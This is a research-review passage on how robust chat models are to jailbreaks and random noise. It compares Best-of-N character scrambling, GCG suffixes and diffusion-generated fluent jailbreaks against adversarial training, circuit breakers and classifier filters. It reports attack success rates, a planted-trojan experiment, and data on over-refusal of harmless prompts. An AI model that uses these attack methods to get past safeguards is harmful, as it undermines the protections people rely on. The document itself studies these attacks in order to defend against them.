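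For the lower bound, they studied a simpler system, a language model that only judges whether a prompt is harmful. It scores many noisy copies and flags the prompt if the average score reaches a threshold τ. Suppose the noise masks each token independently with probability β and the attacker changes d tokens. All d are hidden with probability β^d, and the argument about identical copies then gives

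$$p_{\text{adv}}\ge p_A-(1-\beta^d),$$

where p_A is the average score before the attack and p_adv the average score after it. The factor of 2 disappears because the score only has to stay above a fixed threshold, with no rival gaining votes.

With random token replacement, which has a similar bound, they guaranteed that a detector based on GPT-4o would still flag a harmful request after an average of 2.02 token changes. This is close to the highest useful guarantee, because the researchers judged that these short requests could undergo only about 2.1 changes on average before another change removed their harmful meaning entirely.

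The result depends on a very low threshold, 0.000046. The noise in this test altered a tenth of the tokens, so in the masking formula one changed token could cut a perfect score from 1 to 0.1, and two could cut it to 0.01. A detector with a threshold of 0.5 for the average score would lose its guarantee after a single change. When Chen and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.1 or 0.5 in a smaller set of tests, the average radius fell to zero.

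A threshold this low could make a detector flag many harmless prompts. The researchers chose it using harmless prompts from a standard set of chat questions, but they note that this doesn't give an independent estimate of how often the detector would raise false alarms. Each guarantee also required a million noisy copies of the prompt, far more than a developer could practically run for every message.

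In a second test, they added 20 repetitions of a padding string to each request and let the noise alter more of the text, except for the first ten tokens. A detector based on Llama-3-8B then tolerated an average of 6.41 token changes after those ten, well short of a 20-token suffix. For a suffix of that length, the true robustness of randomised defences could lie anywhere between the low level these proofs guarantee and the 60 to 90 per cent that the attack failed to break.

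### Fluent prompts with no suffix to break

Counting changed tokens makes little sense when an attacker writes a new prompt from scratch. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) collected 100 fluent jailbreaks, such as role-play and invented personas, from more than 40 public sources and tried them on six open models with 14 to 35 billion parameters. The harmful meaning is spread throughout such a prompt, so there is no fragile suffix for random character changes to destroy, and SmoothLLM's guarantee doesn't apply.

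In one case study, the character noise raised the attack success rate. This is less surprising given that attackers in the Best-of-N experiments used the same kind of noise to get harmful answers. A filter for improbable text also failed, flagging none of these attacks in 3,000 records.

A defender can vote over reworded copies of a prompt instead. *Defending Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks via Semantic Smoothing* (2024) describes a system that paraphrases, summarises or otherwise rewrites each copy, with a small trained network choosing the kind of rewrite. Against three attacks on three models, it gave a better balance between safety and ordinary performance than the other defences tested. But it has no guarantee like the one for masking. The masking proof relies on calculating how often two prompts produce identical masked copies, and nobody can do the same calculation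 for a language model's rewordings.

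## Whether robustness to one carries over to the other

In the few experiments that train a model on one kind of input and test it on another, robustness carries over in some directions and hardly at all in others. A developer therefore may not be able to train against only noise or only attacks, whichever is cheaper, and get robustness to both. Adversarial training can make a model resist random typos that it never saw in training, but the same model may still answer harmful requests worded in fluent text. Training on varied fluent prompts has nearly the opposite effect.

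### Prompts that exploit one model and prompts that work on many

The clearest evidence comes from Hu and colleagues' February 2026 study of distributional adversarial training, which divides successful harmful prompts into model-specific and data-specific ones. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model. A data-specific prompt is text likely to precede a harmful response in ordinary writing, so it tends to work on any model that learned from such writing.

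Let q̃(x) be the probability of the prompt x among all prompts that lead to harmful text in natural language, and let p̃(x) be the same probability according to a particular model. A data-specific prompt has a high q̃(x), and because models learn from much the same text, they roughly agree on it:

$$\tilde q(x)\approx\tilde p_1(x)\approx\tilde p_2(x).$$

For a model-specific prompt, model 1 gives a higher probability than natural language does, and other models generally don't share the error:

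$$\tilde q(x)<\tilde p_1(x),\qquad \tilde p_1(x)\gg\tilde p_2(x).$$

A harmful request in the past tense is data-specific, and a GCG suffix is model-specific. Hu and colleagues also count Best-of-N prompts as model-specific. Best-of-N changes characters at random, but the attacker keeps only the changes that worked on one model, and these transferred poorly to five others.

Nobody can write down q̃, so the researchers draw samples from a diffusion language model. An ordinary language model writes from left to right and can only continue a prompt. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blanks and fills them in over several passes, in any order. It learns prompts and responses together, so it can fill in either one when the other is given. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* (2025) introduced the idea of fixing a harmful response y and letting the model fill in the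 prompt. The model then draws prompts approximately from

$$p(x\mid y)=\frac{p(x,y)}{p(y)},$$

which favours prompts that often appear with that response. The model under attack plays no part in this step. The resulting prompts are about as predictable as ordinary user messages, so a filter for improbable text is unlikely to catch them.

The generated prompts also transfer to a commercial model. With 100 prompts per request, they succeeded on 53 per cent of requests to GPT-5 at its minimum reasoning setting, compared with 13 per cent for Best-of-N and 4 per cent for GCG suffixes optimised on a small Llama model.

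The survey *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) points out that developers usually filter harmful text out of training data, so a diffusion generator may itself be unreliable for harms that rarely appear in its training data. Those could include some of the most dangerous topics.

Data-specific prompts are still selected attacks, not user typos. Hu and colleagues chose their training prompts by how well they worked on the model about to be trained. This partly fits the prompts to that model, so the label "data-specific" is not entirely accurate. In testing, they tried many generated prompts on each request and counted a success if any of them worked. A low success rate on these prompts is little evidence of how the model treats someone who spells badly.

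### Training on one kind and testing on another

The table shows attack success rates, in per cent, for Llama-3-8B on 100 harmful requests. Best-of-N sent 1,000 randomly altered copies of each request, and the "unaltered" attack sent the plain request 1,000 times. The last column shows the percentage of requests for which at least one of the five attacks succeeded.

| Training | GCG | PAIR | Unaltered | Best-of-N | Data-specific prompts | Any attack |
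| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 39 | 30 | 33 | 99 | 98 | 100 |
| Embedding search (CAT) | 4 | 13 | 0 | 0 | 88 | 88 |
| Activation search (LAT) | 9 | 15 | 1 | 0 | 94 | 94 |
| Circuit breakers | 3 | 9 | 13 | 56 | 92 | 94 |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 4 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 77 | 77 |
| Data-specific prompts only | 20 | 13 | 4 | 88 | 23 | 88 |
| Data-specific prompts and embedding search | 8 | 8 | 2 | 0 | 32 | 36 |

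CAT training searches for damaging changes to a prompt's embeddings and includes no typos. It still cut Best-of-N's success rate from 99 per cent to zero, and from 98 to 11 per cent on a larger model, Qwen2.5-14B. So robustness to a worst-case search can carry over to random character changes, even when an attacker has 1,000 tries. It did not carry over to fluent text, since data-specific prompts still succeeded on 88 per cent of requests to Llama and 92 per cent to Qwen.

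Training only on data-specific prompts, without the embedding search, cut the success rate of those prompts from 98 to 23 per cent but left that of Best-of-N at 88 per cent. The model had clearly learned to refuse plain requests, since repeating one 1,000 times succeeded only 4 per cent of the time, but Best-of-N's random changes to the characters overcame most of those refusals.

Combining the two kinds of training brought Best-of-N to zero and data-specific prompts to 32 per cent. The 32 per cent is 9 points worse than after training on data-specific prompts alone, but with only 100 requests the difference could be due to chance. The last column fell from 88 per cent after either method alone to 36 per cent, a drop much too large to be due to chance.

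Hu and colleagues removed the usual limit on how far the embedding search can move a prompt, and stopped the search only after a set number of steps. A typo can replace a whole token and move the embeddings a long way, which suggests that removing the limit helped. But that can't fully explain the result, because LAT and MixAT, which normally limit the size of the changes, did almost as well against Best-of-N.

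More varied training prompts also helped. When the researchers raised the number of generated prompts per harmful behaviour from 1 to 16, the success rate of data-specific prompts fell from 54 to 22 per cent. (These models answered slightly fewer harmless prompts than the one in the table, which probably explains why the last figure is 22 and not 32.)

The 32 per cent probably makes the training look more effective than it is, because the test prompts came from the same kind of generator as the training prompts. A better generator finds more weaknesses. *Diffusion LLMs are Natural Adversaries for any LLM* used one trained on about nine times as much text, and it broke the LAT, circuit-breaker and MixAT models on 98, 100 and 88 per cent of requests, respectively. The five attacks in the table also leave out past-tense and translated requests, although Hu and colleagues use these to illustrate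 the weakness they want to fix.

### Optimised suffixes in training, random suffixes in testing

R2D2 trains a model on GCG suffixes of 20 tokens. Vega and colleagues tested whether a Zephyr-7B model trained this way also resisted random suffixes. They tried each harmful request with 25 random suffixes of a given length and counted the attack as successful if the model complied with the request with any of the suffixes. They also added random suffixes to 80 harmless prompts and measured the average share of responses that complied.

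| Suffix length (characters) | Harmful requests answered, Zephyr | Harmful requests answered, R2D2 | Harmless responses that complied, Zephyr | Harmless responses that complied, R2D2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5 | 93.8 | 70.5 | 90.6 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 94.2 | 56.0 | 89.1 | 68.7 |
| 15 | 95.1 | 41.8 | 88.3 | 56.4 |
| 25 | 94.2 | 25.5 | 84.9 | 44.7 |
| 50 | 94.9 | 19.8 | 84.2 | 41.2 |

A random suffix of 25 characters is about 22 tokens long, close to the length used in training. Protection was good at 25 characters and slightly better at 50, but weak at 5. Image classifiers, by contrast, are usually protected only against changes no larger than those used in training.

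The remaining failures were concentrated on a few requests. With 25-character suffixes, the R2D2 model complied on 4.6 per cent of individual tries. If all requests had been equally hard to break, the model would have complied at least once on 69 per cent of them.

Protection was much weaker when the random changes were inside the request. When Vega and colleagues deleted 5 per cent of the characters, at least one of 25 tries succeeded on 98 per cent of requests to Zephyr and 94 per cent of those to R2D2. A stricter count, set to balance the judge's errors, gives 96 and 86 per cent. On unaltered requests, R2D2 had lowered the rate from 86 to 62 per cent, so deleting a few letters removed much of the benefit. These deletions resemble real typing errors far more than a string of nonsense at the end of a request does.

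### Circuit breakers against random noise

Circuit breakers act on a model's internal states rather than on the wording of the prompt, so they should help against both noise and attacks, and they do when the number of tries is small. Vega and colleagues tested six kinds of random change with 25 tries each, and found that circuit breakers cut the average success rate from 84 to 28 per cent on Mistral-7B and from 31 to 14 per cent on Llama-3-8B.

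Much of this protection disappears when the attacker has more tries. Hughes and colleagues broke the Llama-3-8B version with Best-of-N on 52 per cent of requests within 10,000 tries, compared with 94 per cent for Llama 3.1 8B without circuit breakers. They also attacked Cygnet, a commercial system that combines circuit breakers with undisclosed defences, and reached 67 per cent after tuning its system prompt. In the other two studies of the circuit-breaker model, Best-of-N's success rates were 56 and 77 per cent. The studies used different requests, judges and numbers of tries, but the 52 per cent figure is the most reliable because Hughes and colleagues checked the flagged responses by hand.

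In Hu and colleagues' results, GCG succeeded on only 3 per cent of requests to this model, while random noise succeeded on 56 per cent. Random noise can do better because GCG doesn't always find the most damaging prompt. GCG uses gradients to search for a prompt that produces a harmful answer. Circuit breakers may well disrupt those gradients, but Best-of-N doesn't need them. A developer who saw only the GCG result would badly overestimate the model's resistance to noise.

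### Random and adversarial changes to activations

In *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024) compared random with adversarial training more directly. They first planted trojans, hidden triggers that cause a particular wrong output, in each model. They then trained it further on clean data in one of three ways. The first added random changes to the activations in a hidden layer, the second searched for damaging changes of the same size in that layer, and the third searched for damaging changes to the input (for text, to its embeddings).

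For images, the researchers tested an ImageNet classifier against 18 kinds of attack that it had not been trained on. At every balance between ordinary accuracy and robustness, the best model came from adversarial training on activations. Adversarial training on pixels often made the classifier more vulnerable to these new attacks than it had been before.

The results were much closer on text than on images. One text test used a classifier that detects descriptions of injuries, with deceptive examples written by people. Adversarial activation training did best when the goal was to balance ordinary and robust performance, but not at every trade-off between the two. On the researchers' summary measure, it beat embedding-based training by 1.1 per cent, compared with 68 per cent in the image test.

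Casper and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-chat to stop producing undesirable text. On one dataset, random and adversarial training gave nearly the same trade-off between keeping good text and forgetting bad text. On another, adversarial changes to activations worked better than changes to embeddings. The results for trojans reversed between the datasets, even though the trojans were identical. In some runs, all three methods, including random noise, strengthened a trojan even though nothing in the clean data had triggered it.

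Matching the length of the changes also put the random method at a disadvantage, because random changes are much milder than changes of the same length found by search. A fair test would also try longer random changes. Casper and colleagues measured how probable the undesirable text was. They did not use jailbreaks to test whether a model would produce it for a determined user.

### Random suffixes in training, optimised suffixes in testing

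Howe and colleagues roughly reversed the R2D2 test by training text classifiers on random ten-token suffixes and then attacking them with GCG. GCG's success rate fell from above 95 per cent to below 75 per cent on small models, but larger models benefited less. Training on GCG suffixes eventually reduced the rate to below 5 per cent on models of every size.

Howe and colleagues suspect that small models benefit from simply learning that a prompt may end in nonsense, while large models need harder examples. The amount of training could also matter, since they trained the smallest models for up to 250 rounds on random suffixes and the largest for only 5.

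For each example, the program kept drawing random suffixes until one fooled the classifier or a budget of 1,000 to 2,000 draws ran out, so this was not quite noise training. The classifier learned from random changes that had already caused a failure, which should help more against attacks than unselected noise. The protection against GCG was still modest, which agrees with the speech-recognition results of Pizzi and colleagues.

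### What each training set covers

Most of these results make sense if training protects a model against inputs similar to the training inputs. CAT searches in every direction around a prompt for changes that make the model fail, but it starts from a small set of plainly worded prompts. Generated prompts cover much more of natural language, but without a search, training uses only their exact text.

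The same reasoning fits R2D2, which protects against long nonsense endings but not against short ones or missing letters. It also fits the earlier finding that training on a few hundred past-tense examples closed the past-tense gap, and the finding that GCG-trained classifiers failed when the attacker moved the nonsense text to the start of the prompt.

Coverage explains these results better than it would have predicted them. It isn't obvious beforehand that small changes to embeddings would cover scrambled letters but not a fluent rewording. What counts as similar depends on how the model represents the text, which a developer can't tell from the text alone.

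There is also a counterexample. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that learns which attention heads (the parts of a model that pass information between tokens) to strengthen or weaken. The researchers trained it separately on different sets of harmful prompts:

| Harmful prompts in training | Attacks rejected on average (%) | Harmless prompts answered (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain requests, hand-written jailbreaks and GCG | 96.6 | 97.7 |
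| Plain requests only | 96.4 | 98.5 |
| Hand-written jailbreaks only | 98.3 | 97.0 |
| GCG only | 97.2 | 98.0 |

The choice of training prompts hardly mattered here. A method that adjusts only a few attention heads may have little room to memorise what an attack looks like, and may have to strengthen a more general refusal mechanism instead, which would be very useful. However, a model with a high average rejection rate can still be seriously vulnerable to one attack. If a test had ten equally weighted attacks, a rejection rate of 96.4 per cent could mean that nine never succeed and one succeeds 36 per cent of the time.

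### Whether the models just refuse anything unusual

Some of R2D2's protection comes from refusing strange-looking prompts of any kind. The model answered 62 per cent of harmful requests when they were unaltered, but only 25.5 per cent when they had 25-character random suffixes, even though the attacker then had 25 tries instead of one.

The results on harmless prompts support the same conclusion. With suffixes of that length, 85 per cent of Zephyr's responses complied, compared with 45 per cent of R2D2's. Vega and colleagues found that many of the refusals were the exact sentence that R2D2 training had taught the model to use against GCG.

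Indiscriminate refusal could account for roughly half of R2D2's drop in compliance with harmful prompts. R2D2 complied with harmless prompts with suffixes about 53 per cent as often as Zephyr did. If it had treated harmful prompts the same way, compliance per try would have fallen from 83 to about 44 per cent. It actually fell to 4.6 per cent, and the rest of the drop depended on the request being harmful.

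The same explanation works poorly for data-specific prompts, which look like ordinary text. Hu and colleagues trained one model on the 16 most effective generated prompts for each behaviour and another on the 16 least effective. They compared the two at equal rates of compliance with harmless requests, so general caution could not explain a difference between them. The first model resisted data-specific prompts on 78 per cent of requests and the second on 39 per cent. A model trained on just one effective prompt per behaviour resisted on 46 per cent. General caution also does not fit the results in the main table, where CAT refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts than the model trained on data-specific prompts alone, yet was far easier to break with fluent text.

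XSTest can't show whether models refuse harmless prompts that contain random noise, because its prompts have normal spelling. CAT, LAT and MixAT may have near-zero Best-of-N rates partly because they tend to refuse scrambled text, as R2D2 did. To find out, researchers would have to scramble harmless requests in the same way and count the refusals. Vega and colleagues suggest adding such prompts to training, each with its normal answer. Noise training would then teach the model not to refuse because of strange spelling alone, while adversarial training would teach it to resist attacks.

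### The missing experiment

None of these studies trains one version of a chat model on noise and another on adversarial attacks, then tests both versions on real typos and on attacks designed for each. Hu and colleagues had no noise-trained model, and Vega and colleagues tested only models that others had trained. Howe and colleagues used classifiers, not chat models, for their comparison, and Casper and colleagues left out jailbreaks.

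A suitable experiment would train four copies of one safety-trained model on the same harmful and harmless requests. The first copy would see the requests unaltered, the second with random character changes, and the third with the most damaging changes a search could find from the same set of possible changes. The fourth would see both random and searched changes. The copies should receive equal numbers of updates. A second comparison should give them equal computation, because the computation needed for one search could cover many more requests in noise training. The researchers would also have to try several strengths of noise to avoid the handicap in Casper and colleagues' design.

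Researchers would then test each copy on misspelled requests from real users, both harmful and harmless, sampling one reply per request. They would also test it against Best-of-N and an attack adapted to that copy. If one copy failed on 1 per cent of misspelled requests and another on 2 per cent, researchers would need about 2,300 requests per copy for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, whereas the jailbreak tests in this section used between 100 and 450.

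A developer could skip separate noise training if the adversarially trained copy handled real typos as well as the noise-trained one and didn't refuse more misspelled harmless requests. If it did refuse more of them, adversarial training would also need noisy harmless examples. The experiment should use a recent model, since most of the evidence comes from open models with at most 14 billion parameters. The only commercial chat model in the transfer tests, GPT-5, dates from 2025.

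## What each target costs, and when the cost is worth paying

Training a model against attacks can make it refuse harmless prompts because they contain random characters or resemble harmful requests. Whether these refusals are worth accepting depends on how often they happen and how much damage a successful attacker could do.

### What harmless users lose

Vega and colleagues added random suffixes to harmless prompts from MT-Bench, a standard test for chat models. As the suffixes grew to about 25 characters, the adversarially trained model R2D2 refused many more of the prompts, while the same model without adversarial training refused only a few more. Worst-case training therefore made the model less robust to random noise on harmless requests.

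Few people end a question with 25 characters of nonsense, although someone might paste in a tracking code or a garbled file name. Vega and colleagues didn't add typos to the harmless prompts themselves, so the downside for people who spell badly is unknown.

Performance on correctly spelled prompts also falls. Hu and colleagues measured how many of XSTest's harmless but suspicious-looking prompts each of their models answered. They also tested the models' knowledge with MMLU. All figures are percentages.

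| Training | XSTest answered, Llama-3-8B | MMLU, Llama-3-8B | XSTest answered, Qwen2.5-14B | MMLU, Qwen2.5-14B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No extra training | 66.0 | 63.8 | 74.8 | 78.9 |
| Embedding search (CAT) | 46.4 | 63.7 | 54.4 | 78.7 |
| Activation search (LAT) | 44.4 | 61.9 | not tested | not tested |
| MixAT with GCG suffixes | 45.6 | 61.2 | 38.8 | 77.8 |
| Data-specific prompts only | 53.6 | 64.4 | not tested | not tested |
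| Data-specific prompts and embedding search | 46.4 | 63.9 | 46.4 | 77.3 |

Each of the four methods that search for adversarial changes lowered Llama's XSTest score by about 20 points, or roughly 50 of the test's 250 harmless prompts. Training on data-specific prompts without a search lowered it by 12 points, though with so few prompts, part of the difference could be due to chance. Knowledge scores hardly changed, so a developer who checked only those would miss the drop.

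These figures exaggerate the drawback for a typical user, because XSTest's prompts are meant to look harmful. A 20-point fall on XSTest might correspond to a much smaller fall on everyday requests, but Hu and colleagues didn't measure that.

Tuning can recover some of the loss. Hu and colleagues minimise

$$L_{\text{adv}}+\lambda\,D_{\text{KL}},$$

where L_adv is the adversarial loss on harmful prompts and D_KL measures how far the model's predictions on ordinary chats have moved from the original model's. A larger λ keeps the model closer to its original behaviour. They varied λ and the number of steps in the inner search, and found settings at which the model answered nearly as many XSTest prompts as before training.

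Tuning avoided most of the refusals by removing most of the extra protection. At those settings, the model resisted data-specific prompts about as well as models trained with earlier methods, which stopped these prompts on only 6 to 23 per cent of requests in the main results.

However, training on 16 generated prompts per harmful behaviour instead of one improved robustness without visibly lowering XSTest compliance, which stayed at around 40 per cent.

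### Whether the trade-off is inherent

Worst-case training doesn't always lower accuracy on unaltered inputs by much. In the image experiments of Robey and colleagues, it lowered that accuracy by 10 points on CIFAR-10 photographs, but only from 94.4 to 91.2 per cent on photographs of house numbers and from 99.4 to 99.2 per cent on handwritten digits. For the handwritten digits, it raised accuracy under attack from almost zero to 94.5 per cent, even though the attacker could change each pixel about ten times as much as in the photographs. Handwritten digits are easy to tell apart, so a classifier can leave a wide margin between them.

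Robey and colleagues' formula for the best classifier in a simplified problem shows how this works. Suppose a model gives each prompt a score and refuses those above a cut-off t. Scores follow a bell curve with standard deviation 1, centred on m for harmful prompts and −m for harmless ones. If a share π of the training prompts are harmful and the model has to withstand a shift of v in the score, the best cut-off is

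$$t=\frac{\ln\big((1-\pi)/\pi\big)}{2(m-v)}.$$

Take m = 2 and π = 0.9, with an attacker who can shift any score by 1. If each prompt is a list of 3,072 numbers, 99 per cent of random perturbations of the same maximum length lower a harmful prompt's score by less than 0.042. The formula then gives these results:

| The model has to withstand | v | Harmless prompts refused (%) | Harmful prompts missed, unaltered (%) | Harmful prompts missed, under attack (%) |
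| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 7.3 | 0.5 | 6.1 |
| 99% of random perturbations | 0.042 | 7.5 | 0.5 | 5.9 |
| Every perturbation | 1 | 18.4 | 0.1 | 1.8 |

Allowing the model to fail on 1 per cent of perturbations adds almost no false refusals in this example, but gives almost no protection against an attacker. Requiring the model to withstand every perturbation more than doubles the false refusals. A developer could reduce them to 2.3 per cent by training on equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, which moves the cut-off to zero, but the model would then miss 15.9 per cent of harmful prompts under attack.

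With a fixed score, training can only move the cut-off, so the trade-off is unavoidable. It almost disappears if the model learns to separate harmful and harmless prompts better. With m = 4, the cut-off for every perturbation refuses about 1 in 7,000 harmless prompts and misses about 1 in 2,600 harmful ones under attack. Real prompts don't follow two neat bell curves, but the example suggests that developers should look for training data that improves the separation.

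The model may wrongly refuse harmless prompts that are noisy or look suspicious. The ordinary chats in Hu and colleagues' training probably include few of either, so the model sees few examples of answering them. Training on randomly altered harmless prompts, as Vega and colleagues propose, would help with the noisy ones.

A little evidence suggests that such examples help. The circuit-breaker model in Hu and colleagues' comparison was trained partly on XSTest prompts. It answered 67.2 per cent of them, slightly more than the original Llama, and still resisted most GCG and PAIR attacks. It may not have learned to answer harmless prompts outside its training set, but it clearly didn't have to refuse the XSTest prompts to resist those attacks.

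More data can't help when an attacker and an honest user send exactly the same text. Suppose a share h of the people who send a certain question want to do harm, each harmful use costs H, and each false refusal costs c. Refusing is better on average only if

$$hH>(1-h)\,c.$$

If one sender in 10,000 means harm, H has to be at least 9,999 times c. For such prompts, robustness to changes in wording isn't enough, and the developer also needs to estimate senders' intentions and the potential harms.

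### An expected-harm calculation

The same reasoning extends to a whole month of traffic. Suppose users send M harmless requests, of which the model wrongly refuses a share r. Ordinary users also send K harmful requests, once each, and the model answers a share a of them by accident. Finally, n attackers each make N tries at one harmful request, with a chance p of success per try. If an accidental harmful answer costs h and a successful attacker costs H, the expected total cost is

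$$c\,rM+h\,aK+H\,n\big(1-(1-p)^N\big).$$

Every number in the next table is invented. There are 10 million harmless requests, 100,000 harmful requests from ordinary users, and 20 attackers with 1,000 tries each. Losses are in units of one false refusal, so c = 1. The example assumes that noise training handles accidental variation better and adversarial training handles attackers better, an assumption researchers have not yet tested on chat models.

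| | Noise training | Adversarial training |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.5% (50,000) | 2% (200,000) |
| Accidental harmful answers | 0.1% (100) | 0.3% (300) |
| Attacker's chance per try | 1 in 500 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Attackers who succeed, on average | 17.3 | 1.9 |
| Total cost if every harmful answer costs 100 | 61,730 | 230,190 |
| Total cost if an accidental answer costs 100 and a successful attacker costs 1 million | 17.4 million | 2.1 million |

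When harms are small and frequent, noise training does much better, because false refusals make up most of the total harm. When a successful attacker does enormous damage, adversarial training does better by a factor of eight. The two are equal when a successful attacker does as much harm as about 11,000 false refusals. If better training data reduced the adversarially trained model's false refusals to 0.6 per cent and its accidental failures to 0.1 per cent, the break-even point would fall to about 650 false refusals.

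The number of tries matters just as much. With everything else unchanged, the break-even point moves as follows:

| Tries per attacker | Successful attackers, noise training | Successful attackers, adversarial training | Harm per success at which the two are equal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.04 | 0.002 | 4.5 million |
| 100 | 3.6 | 0.2 | 50,000 |
| 1,000 | 17.3 | 1.9 | 11,000 |
| 10,000 | 20.0 | 12.6 | 23,000 |
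| 100,000 | 20.0 | 20.0 | 190 million |

Adversarial training is worth most when attackers have enough tries to break the noise-trained model but too few to break the other one reliably. With a single try, hardly anyone breaks either model, and with 100,000 tries nearly everyone breaks both. (This assumes independent tries and equally difficult requests. If some requests are much harder than others, the benefit fades more slowly.)

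Averages can also mislead when one success is enough for a catastrophe. In the invented example with 1,000 tries, the chance that at least one of the 20 attackers succeeds is 86 per cent for the adversarially trained model and almost 100 per cent for the noise-trained model. If the first successful attacker publishes the answer, later successes add little harm, so adversarial training reduces the chance of catastrophe by only about 14 percentage points. It is still the better choice if the harm is large enough, but neither model would be safe to release on its own.

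### All perturbations, most of them, or those that occur

The best argument for protecting against every perturbation is that attackers choose what they send and can share what works, so a failure that almost never happens by chance may happen thousands of times once someone finds it. Developers who choose this target also don't have to guess which changes are likely.

Critics can reply that the worst-case target is unreachable because a training search finds only some of the failures. Robey and colleagues also argue that worst-case training overcompensates for rare perturbations because it treats all perturbations alike. In a learning problem they construct, tolerating failure on a share ρ of perturbations takes a fixed number of examples, while protecting against all of them takes a number proportional to log₂(1/ρ). That logarithm is about 20 when ρ is one in a million. For some other problems,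 no amount of data is enough to learn a classifier that withstands every perturbation, even though ordinary learning works.

The argument for worst-case training is that aiming for an unreachable target still makes a model more robust than aiming for an easier one. On CIFAR-10, worst-case training gave the classifier substantial protection against attack, whereas Robey and colleagues' method, which aims for robustness to most perturbations rather than all of them, gave none.

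The case for protecting against most perturbations rests partly on practice in control theory and operations research. Systems in those fields often have to work with high probability instead of in every case, because a few rare events account for much of the cost of a worst-case design. A method built on this idea reached 95.0 per cent accuracy on unaltered photographs of house numbers, better than both ordinary and adversarial training.

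The same method scored 3.1 per cent on those images under attack, compared with 44.9 per cent for adversarial training. Robey and colleagues cite research suggesting that adversarial examples occupy regions of very small volume. Tolerating rare failures leaves those regions unprotected. This target therefore makes sense mainly when perturbations are random, or when the provider can limit an attacker's attempts and set the tolerance low enough for that limit. Even then, an attacker may use changes that the developer's random distribution never produces.

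A developer could instead protect only against the variation that occurs in users' prompts. The developer can then focus on the failures people encounter and measure progress on real messages. Artificial noise can stand in for some of those messages. Vega and colleagues cite earlier work in which training machine translation systems on random character changes made them more robust to real users' errors.

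Vega and colleagues also propose correcting typos before a prompt reaches the model. This would help honest users who spell badly and undo many of the random changes that a Best-of-N attacker relies on. Their other suggestions include paraphrasing the prompt and filtering out improbable text, although the filter might also reject prompts from the worst spellers. They tested none of these defences, and recommend them for use against attackers who don't adapt to them.

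The main problem with this target is an attacker who does adapt. What attackers send depends on what the model refuses, so last month's prompts don't predict next month's attacks well. Training on observed traffic also weights prompts by how common they are. If attackers send one prompt in 10,000, their prompts get a ten-thousandth of the weight, however much harm they could do. The developer can give them more weight, but is then weighting prompts by harm instead of frequency.

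These positions conflict less if a developer can choose a different target for each kind of request. Most questions about cooking or spelling need only stable answers under ordinary noise, while requests for help with a biological weapon justify strong protection against attackers, even if it causes some false refusals. The invented calculation supports this division, since the better choice changed with the harm from each successful attack.

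### What developers do in late 2026

Leading developers don't rely on safety training alone for the most harmful requests. *Constitutional Classifiers*, a January 2025 paper from Anthropic, describes one alternative, which uses separate classifiers to check what users send and what the model writes. A program generates the classifiers' training examples from a written list of permitted and restricted content, so developers can cover a new kind of harm by changing the list.

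*Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that a version of Claude 3.5 Haiku with filters for chemical weapons refused over 95 per cent of jailbreak attempts withheld from training, compared with 14 per cent without filters. In a separate test, people spent more than 3,000 hours attacking a filtered system without finding a universal jailbreak, a strategy that reliably extracts detailed answers to most questions on a dangerous topic. This doesn't rule out jailbreaks that work on only a few questions. Both results concern models from before 2025, so they show why developers adopted such filters but not how well current ones perform.

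In the invented example, suppose a filter also stopped 95 per cent of the harmful answers that attackers got from the adversarially trained model. If the model and the filter failed independently, the chance of at least one success would fall from 86 to about 10 per cent. But a prompt that gets past one may well get past the other, which would make the benefit smaller.

Developers can also limit who uses a dangerous model. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) lists this option alongside safety training and removing dangerous knowledge from the model, and notes that jailbreaks can circumvent safety training. Removing dangerous knowledge might make a model less useful, because the same facts often have harmless uses. Shah and colleagues' misuse strategy likewise combines protections in the model with security, access restrictions and monitoring.

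OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, describes a similar approach, which it calls "defense in depth". Its measures include training the model to behave as intended, adding blocking safeguards, and monitoring. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026), OpenAI now requires a model and its safeguards to pass a safety review before moving from research to employee use, and again before public release. Outside testers also examine its most capable models' protections against misuse.

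OpenAI sets stricter requirements for more dangerous abilities. Its *Path to Astra*, dated 1 September 2026, announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With suitable tools and access, a model at this level can find unknown security flaws and work out how to exploit them in many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. OpenAI concluded that Astra needed stronger safeguards. EconoTimes reports that the company later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet safety standards. OpenAI acknowledges that demanding stronger evidence slows its releases.

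Anthropic has also accepted delays. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (30 November 2026) that the risk of misuse for cyberattacks or biological weapons depends on developers' safeguards and how they test them. He thinks good choices can make the risks of AI very small but never zero. The essay proposes legislation requiring risk assessments, testing and outside evaluators inside AI companies.

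It would also block the training or release of models that reach certain levels of capability without matching improvements in safety (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, although Amodei said no specific incident prompted the delay. It could last longer if the company isn't satisfied with its progress by January (Johnson, 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic has also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures can keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*).

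Withholding a model denies it to every harmless user, so it resembles an extreme form of over-refusal. In the invented example, the loss would be at most 10 million units a month, one for each harmless request that goes unanswered. That is less than the expected loss of 17.4 million from releasing the noise-trained model when a successful attacker does 1 million units of harm, but more than the 2.1 million from releasing the adversarially trained one. If users could turn to an older and safer model in the meantime, the loss from each unanswered request would be smaller, and a delay would be easier to justify.
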